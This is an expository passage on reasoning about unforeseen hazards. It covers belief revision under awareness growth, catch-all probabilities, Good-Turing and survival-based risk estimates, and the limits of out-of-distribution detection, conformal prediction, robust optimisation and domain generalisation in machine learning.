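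Steele and Stefánsson give several counterexamples of this sort. In one, you see your partner, who was supposed to be working late, go into your best friend's house, and you conclude that they are having an affair. Then somebody suggests they are planning your surprise party. An affair should now seem less likely relative to an ordinary warm friendship, so the ratio between the probabilities of two possibilities you had already considered has changed.

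Steele and Stefánsson also reject a repair they call Awareness Rigidity, which keeps the old probabilities only on the assumption that the old list was right. Under this principle, the engineer still puts the chance of another blackout at 10 per cent, assuming there was no attack. They reject it partly because of a coin example from Mahtani (2020), in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*. You are about to see the toss of a fair ten-pence coin and believe that the tails side always shows a lion, so heads, tails and lion each have a probability of 0.5. You then realise that some of these coins show Stonehenge instead. Heads should stay at 0.5, since the coin is fair, but lion should fall, perhaps to 0.4. If the ratios of heads to tails and heads to lion both stayed at one to one, Stonehenge would have a probability of zero. Awareness Rigidity fails because it keeps the chance of a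 lion, given heads or a lion, at 0.5, when it should now be 0.4/0.9, or about 0.44.

Steele and Stefánsson conclude that no general rule governs how beliefs should change when a new possibility comes as a surprise. Other philosophers have kept looking for one. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, splits the process into two stages, revising the set of possibilities and then extending beliefs to it. Roussos argues that Mahtani's cases show the need for a theory of the first stage before anyone can state a rule for the second. Richard Pettigrew examined whether the usual arguments for Bayesian updating could supply a rule. He found that arguments that support the same rule for new evidence lead to different conclusions when people become aware of new possibilities.

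Despite the dispute, reverse Bayesianism still works in practice for rival explanations that the new possibility does not help to distinguish. Any other probability that the new possibility affects, such as the chance of another blackout, has to be worked out again.

### Reserving some probability for "something else"

The engineer could have avoided a probability of zero by reserving, say, 0.05 for "something else", which philosophers call a catch-all hypothesis. When the colleague mentions an attack, the engineer can divide that 0.05 between "attack" and a smaller "something else", so the probabilities add up to 1 both before and after the change.

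*The Nature of Awareness Growth* (de Canson, 2024) argues that all growth in awareness is an increase in the ability to tell possibilities apart. Someone who has never heard of short stories might think a wrapped book is a novel or a collection of poems. On de Canson's account, this person already has a third possibility in mind, that the book is neither, and learning about short stories lets them make a distinction within it. If so, ordinary Bayesian theory can handle awareness growth without adding to the list of possibilities.

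Critics reply that nobody can sensibly give a probability to a hypothesis without knowing its content. The philosopher of science Wesley Salmon wrote of the "utter intractability" of the catch-all. The difficulty is worst when evidence arrives, because updating requires estimating how likely that evidence would be if the catch-all were true. Suppose the engineer discovers that switches in three cities opened at the same second, which any of the listed causes would produce one time in 1,000. The probability of "something else" rises from 5 to about 34 per cent if it would produce this pattern one time in 100, but falls to about 0.5 per cent if it would do so one time in 10,000. The engineer has no obvious way to choose between these two rates.

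De Canson answers that people often know useful things about a catch-all. If the friend who gave the book loves experimental literature, "neither a novel nor poems" may be the most likely option. Conversely, ordinary hypotheses can be hopeless to assess, as when someone who knows no physics has to choose between two named theories of fundamental physics. This is a good argument against the claim that catch-alls are uniquely defective, but it helps less with the switches. An engineer might know that one investigation in 20 ends with a cause nobody suspected at the start, which would justify the initial 5 per cent. The engineer could still have no idea how often such causes open switches in three cities at once.

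Steele and Stefánsson object to a catch-all that covers every other way the world might be, because it is hard to see how anyone could grasp it. They also want to describe people who don't suspect that their list is incomplete, and it would be odd to say those people have a belief about what is missing. But Steele and Stefánsson accept a more modest catch-all for someone who suspects that they have left something out.

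Someone who gives a probability to a hazard they have not thought of can be held to a standard, even though no general rule covers surprises. Under the principle Steele and Stefánsson call Awareness Reflection, your probability now should equal the average of the probabilities you expect to have once you are more aware. Suppose you give 0.4 to sun, 0.4 to cloud and 0.2 to some weather you have not thought of. You may think it equally likely that, on learning what the missing weather is, you will give it 0.1 or 0.3, because those average 0.2. If you expect to settle on 0.3, you should move to 0.3 today. The principle assumes that nothing else, such as a mind-altering drug, affects your judgment in the meantime. If you violate it, you can be offered a series of bets that you will accept one by one and that together guarantee a loss.

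Steele and Stefánsson apply the modest catch-all to a proposal to cool the planet by putting reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. A policymaker might favour the scheme under every outcome on the list and still turn it down. As an illustration, if the listed outcomes are worth +10 on average and there is a 5 per cent chance of an unlisted one worth −300, the expected value is 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 300 = −5.5. The result depends almost entirely on the probability and value assigned to the unlisted outcome. They suggest basing these two figures on experience, such as whether the unforeseen effects of earlier technologies were mostly bad, and on how novel and complicated the decision is.

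### A model of expecting to be surprised

Karni and Vierø's first model described people who never expect to make another discovery, however many they have already made. *Awareness of Unawareness* (Karni and Vierø, 2014) adds an outcome meaning "none of the above". In its example, a patient can choose between two medicines. Each can succeed, fail or do something nobody has thought of, such as cause an unknown side effect years later. That makes 3 × 3 = 9 possible states of the world. The patient can fully describe only the four in which neither medicine has an unknown outcome. With five medicines there would be 243 states, and the patient could fully describe 32.

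In this model, beliefs still follow the ratio rule, but the patient also assigns a probability to the states with an unknown outcome and a value to that outcome. The value is low if the patient fears the unknown and high if the patient is excited by it. Two patients with the same beliefs about success and failure may therefore choose different medicines. Steele and Stefánsson think the model makes this value too much a matter of temperament, when past experience of side effects could inform it.

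In the model, a discovery can also increase the sense of ignorance. When explorers mapped a new coast, less of the Earth remained unknown. The discovery of DNA's structure answered one question but raised many others, and people could reasonably conclude that they had been more ignorant than they thought. Hazards can follow either pattern. Finding the last large asteroid on a collision course would leave fewer hazards unknown, but the first engineered virus would be a reason to expect other hazards from the same techniques.

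### Friedman's objection

Milton Friedman rejected Knight's distinction. In a passage that Kay quotes, he wrote that we may treat people "as if they assigned numerical probabilities to every conceivable event". The argument behind this goes back to Frank Ramsey in the 1920s. Suppose someone will pay £60 for a ticket worth £100 if there is a pandemic this decade, and £60 for a ticket worth £100 if there isn't. If they buy both, they will pay £120 and receive £100 whatever happens. People can be sure of avoiding such losses only if their choices match a consistent set of probabilities.

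Kay replies that sensible people refuse most bets, so they can't be trapped by them. If asked about a horse race several years away, they say they don't know. They are right to be wary, because anyone who offers a bet may know more than they do.

This works well against bookmakers but less well for public decisions. A government that spends nothing on general emergency reserves has in effect made a bet, but its choice reveals much less than Friedman's argument needs. If a reserve costs £1 billion and would halve a loss of £1 trillion, buying it is worthwhile on average whenever the chance of that loss is above 0.2 per cent, so a government that buys it could believe the chance is 0.3 per cent or 30 per cent.

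The word "conceivable" raises a further difficulty. Before the colleague spoke, the engineer behaved exactly as if an attack had a probability of zero. An economist could use that number to predict the engineer's choices, but it would be useless for deciding how much to spend on protecting the grid, because it would only reflect the engineer's failure to think of an attack.

### Estimating the unseen from what has been seen once

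Sometimes the data themselves contain evidence about what is missing from them. Alan Turing and I. J. Good worked on this problem as codebreakers in the Second World War, and Good published the method in 1953. If N₁ is the number of kinds that have appeared exactly once in n observations, then

chance that the next observation is of a new kind ≈ N₁ / n.

Suppose a safety team has recorded 1,000 incidents, and 40 kinds of incident have occurred only once each. The estimated probability that the next incident will be of a new kind is 40/1,000, or 4 per cent. To see why, imagine that an incident picked at random from the record had happened last. It would have been of a new kind if no other recorded incident was of the same kind, which is true of 40 of the 1,000.

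If kind i has probability pᵢ, the expected number of kinds seen exactly once in n observations is Σ n pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹. Dividing by n gives Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹, which is the chance that the last observation is of a kind absent from the n − 1 before it. So the estimate is right on average, apart from a difference of one observation, and nobody has to list the unseen kinds or know how many there are. If another 20 kinds had occurred exactly twice, the sampling error would be about 1.7 percentage points either way.

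This is an answer to the claim that nothing can be said about unlisted possibilities. Steele and Stefánsson mention related work by Sandy Zabell, who extended statistical inference to species that nobody has yet seen. In both cases the probability is for "something new", whatever it turns out to be.

But the 4 per cent does not measure severity. A new kind of incident could be a mislabelled file or a release of nerve gas. Almost all of the estimate also comes from the more common unseen kinds. A catastrophe with a chance of one in 100,000 per incident contributes only 0.001 percentage points to the 4, so the safety team's data would look the same whether or not several such catastrophes were possible. The average harm from the 40 incidents is also a poor guide to severity, because one enormous loss can outweigh thousands of small ones.

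The estimate also assumes that incidents are independent and that the process producing them does not change. Suppose a new technology arrived after the 900th incident, and 25 of the 40 one-off kinds appeared in the last hundred incidents. At least a quarter of those hundred incidents were of kinds nobody had recorded before, so 4 per cent is far too low an estimate of the chance that the next incident will be of a new kind. If the technology arrives tomorrow, the existing record will show no such increase.

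For global hazards, it is also hard to decide what counts as a kind. Seven disasters since 1914 illustrate the problem: two world wars, the 1918 influenza, HIV, COVID-19, and the financial crises that began in 1929 and 2007. If they are sorted into wars, pandemics and financial crises, every kind has occurred at least twice, so the estimated chance that the next disaster will be of a new kind is zero. If each disaster counts as its own kind, the estimate is 100 per cent. A safety team with thousands of incidents and a settled classification can learn something from the method, but seven disasters are too few, and the estimate depends almost wholly on how they are classified.

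### What survival shows about natural hazards

Human survival gives a better estimate for one class of hazards, because it does not require anyone to sort them. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, start from the fact that our species has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the chance of extinction from natural causes were μ in every year, the chance of surviving that long would be

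(1 − μ)²⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰.

If the annual probability of human extinction from natural causes, μ, were one in 14,000, the chance of surviving 200,000 years would be less than one in a million. "An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction" therefore concludes that the true risk is almost guaranteed to be lower. If μ were one in 87,000, the chance of surviving would be about 10 per cent, so the true risk is likely, though less certainly, to be below one in 87,000 too. The rule of three uses the same reasoning, and for 200,000 years without an extinction it gives a 95 per cent upper limit of about one in 67,000.

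This method is especially useful because it covers natural hazards nobody has thought of. An unknown kind of stellar explosion would have killed our ancestors just as a known kind would, so their survival is evidence about both. The longer history of the genus *Homo* gives a tighter limit, with an annual risk likely below one in 870,000, or roughly one in 8,700 per century.

People can only look back on a history that humanity survived, so that history is bound to look mild, but Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think this bias is unlikely to affect their limits. They also compared the limits with evidence that does not depend on our survival in the same way, including the extinction rates of other mammals and the lifespans of other human species, and found that the limits were consistent with it.

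The limits do not apply to new technologies, because those 200,000 years contained no nuclear arsenals or engineered pathogens. Only years in which a hazard was present count as evidence about it. By the rule of three, 81 years of nuclear weapons without an extinction cannot exclude an annual risk as high as about one in 27. A technology five years old could carry an annual risk of 45 per cent and still have a 5 per cent chance of having caused no extinction so far. A technology that nobody has invented has no years of record, so the record sets no limit on its risk.

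### Ord's one in 30

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord estimated a one in six chance of an existential catastrophe (human extinction or some other permanent destruction of humanity's potential) in the next hundred years. He put the chance from unforeseen risks of human origin at about one in 30, a fifth of the total and the same as for engineered pandemics. His estimate for all natural risks together was about one in 10,000, which is close to the upper limit implied by how long the genus *Homo* has survived.

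Ord's estimate of one in 30 is not based on a comparable record. Ord imagined asking leading scientists in 1930 to list the existential risks of the following century, and concluded that they would have missed most of the human-made risks in the book. Ord also saw no sign that people were creating or discovering such risks more slowly. These are good reasons to expect that today's list is also incomplete, but one in 30 cannot be calculated from them. Ord presented the estimates as overall judgments, meant to be of the right order of magnitude.

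Ord's estimate can be split into the number of dangerous technologies that will appear and the chance that each causes an existential catastrophe. Suppose three unforeseen technologies capable of causing one appear in the next hundred years. If each has a 1 per cent chance of doing so, the total risk is about 3 per cent, close to Ord's estimate. If each has a 0.1 per cent chance, the total is 0.3 per cent, and if each has a 5 per cent chance, it is 14 per cent. History gives some guidance on how many dangerous technologies to expect in a century. It gives much less on how likely each is to cause an existential catastrophe, since none has done so yet and the most dangerous are recent, so estimating that chance relies more on judgment.

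Someone who adds up a list of risks and leaves out unforeseen hazards treats their probability as zero. That is harder to defend than one in 30, given how much the scientists of 1930 would have missed. But the one in 30 estimate is easy to misuse in a table beside risks with better evidence, because all the rows look equally well supported. A funder who relies on it should at least check whether the same project would still be worth paying for at one in 300.

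## Can a system tell that it is outside its experience?

A model in use may have to deal with an unfamiliar case within a second. Many developers therefore add out-of-distribution detection, which looks for signs that a case is unlike the training data. If such detectors were reliable, a model would not need to be right about a new hazard, because the system could hand the case to a person or another system in time.

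### A score, a threshold and a fallback

A detector computes a score S(x) for each case x, with higher values for more familiar cases. In the notation of Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, it accepts x as normal if

S(x) ≥ λ

and flags it otherwise. Developers rarely have examples of the hazard, so they often set the threshold λ from normal cases alone, for instance so that the detector accepts 95 per cent of them. The system also needs a fallback for flagged cases, such as giving no answer, calling a person or switching to a simpler method.

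If a detector rejects 5 per cent of normal cases, its false alarms can far outnumber its correct ones. Suppose a system handles 10,000 cases a day, ten of them are new, and the detector catches half of those. It will raise about 505 flags, of which five are correct. The people who check the flags will soon be tempted to treat every flagged case as normal.

Researchers usually compare detectors by their AUROC, which does not depend on the threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen normal case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen new one, so a perfect detector has an AUROC of 1 and random guessing gives 0.5.

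### Confidence, distance and density

The simplest scores use the model's own confidence. An image classifier computes a number zₖ for each category k, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities:

pₖ = e^(zₖ) / Σ e^(zⱼ), summed over every category j.

The score is the largest probability. If the logits for cat, plane and truck are 6, 1 and 0, the classifier gives "cat" a probability of 99 per cent. Logits of 1, −4 and −5 produce the same probabilities, even though every category has weaker support, because the probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Some detectors therefore use the largest logit instead. The probabilities also add up to one over the known categories, which leaves nothing for a dog, just as the conservationist's list left nothing for a moth that became a pest.

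Other scores are based on distance. Before its final step, a network turns each input into a list of numbers, called internal features. A detector can store the typical features of each category and measure how far a new case is from the nearest one. The popular Mahalanobis distance accounts for normal variation, so a gap of five units counts for much more in a feature that usually varies by one than in a feature that usually varies by ten.

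Density scores come from a separate model that estimates how probable each input is, and the detector flags improbable ones. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) show that this approach, which seems the most principled, can go wrong even when the estimates are accurate. Suppose half of a photograph collection shows dogs, spread evenly over 1,000 breeds, and half shows cats, spread evenly over ten. Each dog breed has a probability of 1/2,000 and each cat breed 1/20, so a detector that works at the level of breeds will rate every dog as 100 times less probable than any cat.

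A worse model of the data can even make a better detector, depending on where the new cases fall. In another of their examples, normal values follow a bell curve around 0 and new values follow one around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The correct density model flags values far from 0 in either direction and gets an AUROC of 0.86. A badly wrong model that puts the normal data far below 0 flags the highest values and gets 0.92. If the new values had centred on −2 instead, the wrong model would have scored 0.08 and the correct one still 0.86.

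### A no-free-lunch theorem for detectors

Seleznova, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *GradPCA*, turn this into a short proof that no detector works against everything. Take any detector and let a be the share of normal cases it accepts. Now choose a new distribution that puts the same share a of its cases in the region the detector accepts. The detector flags the remaining 1 − a. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on normal and new cases, is

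½ [a + (1 − a)] = ½.

That is no better than chance, however sophisticated the detector and however much normal data its developers had. The result can be even worse if the detector accepts 95 per cent of normal cases and every new case, which gives a balanced accuracy of 47.5 per cent.

Like the no-free-lunch theorems for learning, this one allows every conceivable distribution, including a "new" one identical to the old, where there is nothing to detect. Seleznova and colleagues therefore aim only to flag inputs outside the region where normal inputs can occur. In the earlier example of birds in woods and cars in streets, shape and background always agree, so every normal photograph satisfies s = b. A bird in a street has s = 1 and b = −1, so it must be new. Their theorem extends this to any continuous features. If part of a case's feature vector points in a direction absent from all normal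 cases, the case must be outside the normal region.

The certificate works in one direction only, since a case that satisfies s = b may still be new. It also requires features that represent both shape and background, but a network that classifies by background alone need not represent shape. With a finite sample, developers have to estimate the normal directions and allow a margin for error.

In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) asked what else must be true for an algorithm to learn detection from normal cases alone. They proved that a known minimum distance between normal and new cases is enough. The detector can accept everything within that distance of a normal example and flag the rest. It will never accept a new case, and its false alarms will become rarer as examples fill in the normal region. A lack of overlap between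 the two groups is not enough by itself, because infinitely many boundaries fit any finite sample and new cases may lie in the gaps between the normal examples. It is enough if there is also a limit on how abruptly the probability density of either group can change.

These results make detection look less hopeless than the coin toss does, but it can require an enormous number of examples. Dividing the range of one measurement into ten intervals gives ten cells to fill with examples, and doing the same for ten measurements gives ten billion combinations to fill. Some hazards also closely resemble past data. A new virus may cause the same cough and fever as influenza, and a slowly warming climate leaves no gap between normal summers and new ones.

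### Why ambiguity is not novelty

Li and colleagues make a more basic complaint, that the usual scores measure ambiguity instead of novelty. Low confidence means that a case is hard to place among the known categories. Such a case may not be novel, and a case that is novel, because it comes from a different distribution, may be easy to place.

Suppose a classifier gives the probability of "truck" as 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where z is a weighted sum of features. Typical trucks have z = 2 and typical cars have z = −2. The detector flags any case where the classifier is less than 80 per cent confident.

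| Photograph | z | Confidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary truck | 2 | 88 per cent | accepted, correctly |
| Familiar pickup, half car and half truck | 0 | 50 per cent | flagged, a false alarm |
| Dog with some truck-like features | 6 | 99.8 per cent | accepted, a miss |

The classifier assigns higher confidence to the dog than to a real truck because its confidence keeps rising with distance from the boundary between the categories, even where there are no data. In *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning*, Du (2025) attributes this to the usual practice of minimising average error on familiar data, which does not train a model to be less confident on unfamiliar data.

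Both kinds of mistake occurred in Li's experiments. A small network trained to tell cars from trucks confidently labelled dogs as trucks. Large classifiers were much less certain about familiar photographs that contained several objects, and confidence scores separated these photographs from new images with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Across 14 models and three collections of new images, the standard confidence score accepted an average of 66.5 per cent of the new images when the threshold was set to accept 95 per cent of normal ones.

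Distance scores failed for a different reason. Li's team trained a network on planes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The Mahalanobis distance distinguished the dogs from the familiar classes with an AUROC of only 0.537, where 0.5 is chance. Training had not required the network to tell cats from dogs, so it gave them nearly the same features.

Larger models, which learn more features, reduced the problem but did not solve it. On the hardest collection, the miss rate of the standard confidence score fell from 77 per cent for a ResNet-50 to 56 per cent for the largest network, which had trained on images from across the internet. To find out how well the features could separate normal from new images at best, the team also trained a simple classifier on labelled examples of both, which a real detector would not have. Even with the largest network, this classifier's AUROC was below 0.95,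 where 1 is perfect, and the existing detectors did worse.

Much of the remaining gap came from features that were irrelevant to the difference. Keeping only the most useful features raised the Mahalanobis AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average, but the selection that worked best for one collection of new images made detection worse on others. A larger network has more features, but this doesn't help identify which ones the next novelty will affect. More data of the same kind doesn't solve the problem either. Some detectors use uncertainty about a model's parameters, which shrinks as familiar data accumulate, even though the world still contains as many unfamiliar things as before.

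Li and colleagues call the shortfall of their labelled classifier irreducible, which is a little strong, because the classifier was linear and a more flexible one might have done better. In *MOOD*, a 2026 benchmark of models that predict the properties of materials, however, flexible and linear classifiers differed by only 0.023 on average. On three of its five tasks, even the labelled linear classifier had an AUROC of about 0.5, so the features contained almost no usable information about whether a material was new.

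One way to help a system detect unfamiliar inputs is to add a category for "anything else". Li's team tried this with a network that classified images of keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as training examples for the extra category. The network identified bottles and cans as new, but not hamsters and mice, which look more like porcupines. Du's remedy is to generate artificial outliers for training. In Li's test, training on real outliers improved the detection of most new categories but reduced accuracy on altered images of familiar ones by more than 10 per cent. That loss would matter to a hospital that buys a new scanner, which would usually prefer a model that still works to one that rejects every image.

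### How good are detectors in practice?

Some detectors do well on categories absent from their training data, and some of their apparent failures are errors in the test. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.326 for a detector meant to flag memos as a new type of document. Memos had been in the training data, so the detector correctly classed them as familiar. After Balachandran removed them and retrained the models, the AUROC rose to 0.911. For three other document types it was between 0.82 and 0.89. But on newsgroup posts about Macintosh hardware, every detector trained only on normal posts scored between 0.51 and 0.60, while a classifier trained on labelled examples reached 0.88.

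Choosing a more accurate model doesn't reliably improve detection either. Krumpl and colleagues tested 21 detectors on 56 versions of ResNet-50, trained on the same photographs with different methods. Detection improved with accuracy up to the level of the standard version, about 76 per cent, and then levelled off or declined slightly. No detector was best for every model. The pattern in *Accuracy on the Line* evidently doesn't extend to detecting new categories. Some of the training methods that raise accuracy also compress a network's features, which leaves normal and new images closer together.

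### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, a method from the 1990s, gives a range of answers with a guarantee, at a chosen confidence level, that the range includes the correct one. Bellotti and Zhao (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI*, give the example of a patient who has one of four diseases, A, B, C or D. Where an ordinary model outputs only "B", a conformal predictor set to 95 per cent confidence might output "B or D", and the doctor can then order a test that distinguishes the two.

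To build a conformal predictor, developers take calibration cases that were not used in training and measure how badly the correct answer fits the model's prediction in each. They use these measurements to set a limit on misfit. With 99 calibration cases and a target of including the correct answer 95 per cent of the time, the limit is the 95th smallest misfit. For a new patient, the predictor lists every disease whose misfit is within the limit.

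The guarantee requires the 99 old cases and the new one to be exchangeable, which means that every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely. The new case's misfit is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so there is a 95 per cent chance that its rank is between 1 and 95, in which case the list includes the true disease. This holds even if the underlying model is poor, although a poor model produces longer lists.

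A new hazard breaks exchangeability, because cases from after its arrival are not interchangeable with those from before. The first French lockdown, for example, made the average error of Électricité de France's electricity demand model about 3.5 times as large. If the errors followed a bell curve around zero and all grew by that factor, a range that had contained the true demand on 95 per cent of days would have contained it on only about 43 per cent.

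The guarantee is also an average over all cases, so it can hold even when every prediction about a rare hazard is wrong. Bellotti and Zhao describe a predictor with 89.5 per cent coverage overall, close to its target of 90, but 94 per cent for men and 85 per cent for women. Developers can calibrate separately for groups they have listed in advance, but no method can guarantee coverage for every group from a finite sample.

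When a forecast's ranges miss more often than they should, the misses can at least serve as a warning. If misses are independent, a 95 per cent range has about a one in 2,000 chance of missing on at least three days out of four, so when that happens, something has probably changed. This check works well for electricity forecasts because the true figure arrives the next day. A lender may wait years to learn whether a borrower defaults, and a hazard that does all its damage on the first day is over before the evidence can build up.

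### The unfamiliar mushroom

A system that correctly detects an unfamiliar case must still decide what to do. Lehman and colleagues imagine an artificial agent that has learned to identify edible mushrooms by the size and thickness of their caps. It comes across a new kind whose measurements resemble those of edible ones. A neural network would probably classify it as food, but they argue that the agent should leave it alone, because small differences between species can be deadly and the agent has no experience of this one.

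Refusal is sensible because the possible loss is so large. If death is 10,000 times as bad as missing a meal, eating the mushroom is worthwhile only if the chance that it is deadly is below about one in 10,000. A classifier that gives a 99 per cent probability that it is edible is therefore far from adequate. By the rule of three, someone would need about 30,000 safe meals of one kind of mushroom to be 95 per cent confident that the risk per meal is low enough. Resemblance to other species cannot replace those meals unless there is another reason, such as chemistry, to expect similar mushrooms to be similarly safe.

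### When refusing is dangerous

The agent can skip the mushroom because it can eat something else. Lehman and colleagues note that even when a system recognises a situation as new, the right response may be a high-stakes decision that depends on the circumstances. Bellotti and Zhao mention 11 crashes between 2018 and 2021 in which Tesla cars on Autopilot hit stationary emergency vehicles. A detector that flagged the scene would have helped only if the car then responded safely, and stopping suddenly in a fast lane might have caused a different crash.

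So the system's designers have to compare the risk of acting with the risk of the fallback, including any delay. Suppose a hospital's model misjudges 20 per cent of unfamiliar patients, a doctor misjudges 10 per cent, and on a normal day waiting for the doctor harms another 3 per cent. If all these harms are equally serious, calling the doctor is better, by 13 per cent to 20. In an epidemic the wait may grow to many hours and harm 25 per cent. The doctor's total is then 35 per cent, and it would be better to act on the model's answer, even though the patient is just as unfamiliar. A threshold set on a normal day will refer that patient to the doctor regardless. (The hospital is also unlikely to know the 20 per cent figure, since few unfamiliar patients will have been in its tests.)

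Emergencies lengthen the wait for human help because they make many cases unfamiliar at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked remote staff to confirm the decision. The company said that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a surge in requests created a backlog and the resulting delays added to the congestion. Each request may have been reasonable by itself, but staff who could handle occasional requests could not keep up when many cars asked at once.

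Switching to a simpler automatic method avoids the queue, but the simpler method may perform worse than the failing model it replaces. This happened with the Saturday model of electricity demand during the French lockdown.

Designers can find some of these problems in advance without knowing which hazard will come. A hospital can switch its model off for a day, send every case to the doctors, and measure how long patients wait. A taxi company can simulate half its fleet asking for help in the same minute.

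## Can training make a system robust to changes its designers did not specify?

Detectors and fallbacks limit the damage once a model meets something unfamiliar. Developers can also try to train a model that keeps working in unfamiliar conditions. They have no data from the future, so every such method relies on an assumption about it, for example that new cases will be close to old ones or will obey the same physical laws. That assumption largely determines which hazards the method can help with.

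### The worst distribution nearby

Ordinary training minimises the average loss under one distribution, the one that produced the data. Distributionally robust optimisation minimises the average loss under the worst distribution in a chosen set 𝒫:

min over x of [ max over P in 𝒫 of E_P ℓ(x, Z) ]

Here x is the decision (for a machine-learning model, its adjustable numbers), Z is the uncertain outcome, ℓ is the loss, and E_P is the average under the distribution P. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) traces the idea to Herbert Scarf's 1958 study of how much stock a newsvendor should order when only the mean and variance of demand are known. Today the set often contains every distribution within some distance r of the historical data, so the designer must choose r and a way to measure distance.

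One popular measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

KL(P, P̂) = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / p̂ᵢ)

where p̂ᵢ is the share of past cases with outcome i, and pᵢ is the probability of that outcome under P. If an outcome has never occurred, p̂ᵢ is zero, and any positive pᵢ makes the divergence infinite. No choice of r will then let P into the set. Suppose a town's record contains 90 dry years and ten years with shallow floods. The method can prepare the town for a shallow flood every year, but a deep flood keeps a probability of exactly zero. The set usually leaves out the truth as well. *Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* (2015) points out that if the true distribution is continuous, as it is for flood depths, it lies outside every such set built from a finite sample. The method is still useful for a hazard that is in the data but too rare to affect the average.

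The Wasserstein distance treats probability like a pile of earth and measures the work needed to rearrange it, which is the amount moved times the distance. If the highest flood in a hundred-year record reached 1 metre, moving its 1 per cent of probability up to 6 metres takes 0.01 × 5 = 0.05 units of work. A set with r = 0.05 therefore allows a 6-metre flood a probability of up to 1 per cent, and a 51-metre flood up to 0.1 per cent. An ordinary Wasserstein set excludes no outcome on the designer's scale, but limits an outcome's probability more tightly the further it lies from the record. A stricter version, the ∞-Wasserstein set, allows no case to move by more than r. With r = 0.5 metres, it rules out every flood above 1.5 metres.

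*Data-Driven Two-Stage Conic Optimization with Zero-One Uncertainties* (Subramanyam, El Tonbari and Kim, 2020) shows how planning for the worst case among probability distributions close to the data can help with new combinations of known failures. In its example, a planner buys capacity on routes through three stations, any of which can fail, and pays 1,000 for each unit of unmet demand. If the record contains no failures, the planner has no reason to buy spare routes. Minimising the average cost over past cases took at least 1,000 observations to get within 5 per cent of the best possible cost. Planning for the worst case in a Wasserstein set, which contains every distribution within a chosen distance of the data, did much better with the same observations, even with a radius of only 0.001. Its results also varied less from sample to sample.

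That set measured the distance between two cases by counting the stations whose status differed. With a measure that treats any two different cases as equally far apart, the method did no better than planning for the average. The only unseen case it then included was the failure of the whole network, in which spare routes are useless because every station is down.

Wasserstein sets can help with gray swans and new combinations if the designer's measure of distance reflects how the world changes, but they can't help with a kind of hazard nobody has conceived. Z, for example, describes only whether stations work or fail, so it can't represent a cyberattack that makes failed stations report that they are working.

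### Relations that hold across environments

Domain generalisation uses data from several environments, such as hospitals or countries, to find relations that hold in all of them. In the earlier example of birds and cars, suppose that shape gives the right answer 90 per cent of the time everywhere, while background is right 98 per cent of the time in one country and 80 per cent in another. A model trained on the pooled data might rely on background. Invariant risk minimisation is designed to find features for which the same final classifier is best in every environment, so it should lead the model to rely on shape.

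The reasoning behind this is that if people change one part of the world, the causal mechanisms they left alone should keep working as before, while correlations that depended on the changed part may disappear. But the training environments have to differ in ways that expose the unreliable correlations. If background were equally reliable in every country, training could not reveal that it might fail elsewhere. Google Flu Trends had this problem because searches for bronchitis had tracked flu through several winters before they stopped doing so in 2009.

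*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) tested these methods on equal terms. Its testbed, DomainBed, had seven image collections, each divided into several environments. The study hid one environment at a time, trained on the others, and measured accuracy on the hidden one, using 45,900 trained networks in total. The table gives accuracy in per cent for plain training on the pooled data and three of the eight alternatives. Group DRO, a form of distributionally robust optimisation, gives more weight to the environments with the largest errors. CORAL makes the average and spread of a network's features match across environments.

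| Method | Average of seven collections | Coloured digits | Coloured digits, settings tuned on the hidden environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 67.0 | 52.0 | 58.5 |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 66.0 | 51.8 | 70.2 |
| Group DRO | 65.5 | 52.0 | 61.2 |
| CORAL | 67.2 | 51.7 | 57.6 |

No method beat plain training's average by more than one point, however the researchers chose its settings. The last column, for the coloured digits, is more encouraging. In that test, the relation between a digit's colour and its label changes from one environment to the next, which is the kind of change invariant risk minimisation is designed to handle. It beat plain training by almost 12 points there, but only when its settings had been tuned on the hidden environment, and nobody can tune a model on a hazard that has not happened.

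Later results are mixed. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) lists several studies in which plain training was hard to beat. In one of them, a better-tuned version outperformed all the recent specialised methods on DomainBed. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) reports larger differences on PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. Plain training reached 83.8 per cent, invariant risk minimisation 81.1, and the best of the newer methods 87.3. That method divides its work among specialised sub-networks, so some of the gain may come from the network's design.

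Vuong, Vo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Domain Generalization Fail?* that domain generalization fails because its theory assumes many varied environments, while real datasets have few. They also argue that existing methods pursue conditions that would make success more likely but violate others that success requires. A method in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) tries to avoid assuming a particular type of shift by treating environments as random draws and aiming for a model that does well in, say, 99 per cent of them. But the PACS dataset has only four environments, and by the rule of three, it takes about 300 without a failure to be 95 per cent confident that the model will fail in fewer than one in a hundred.

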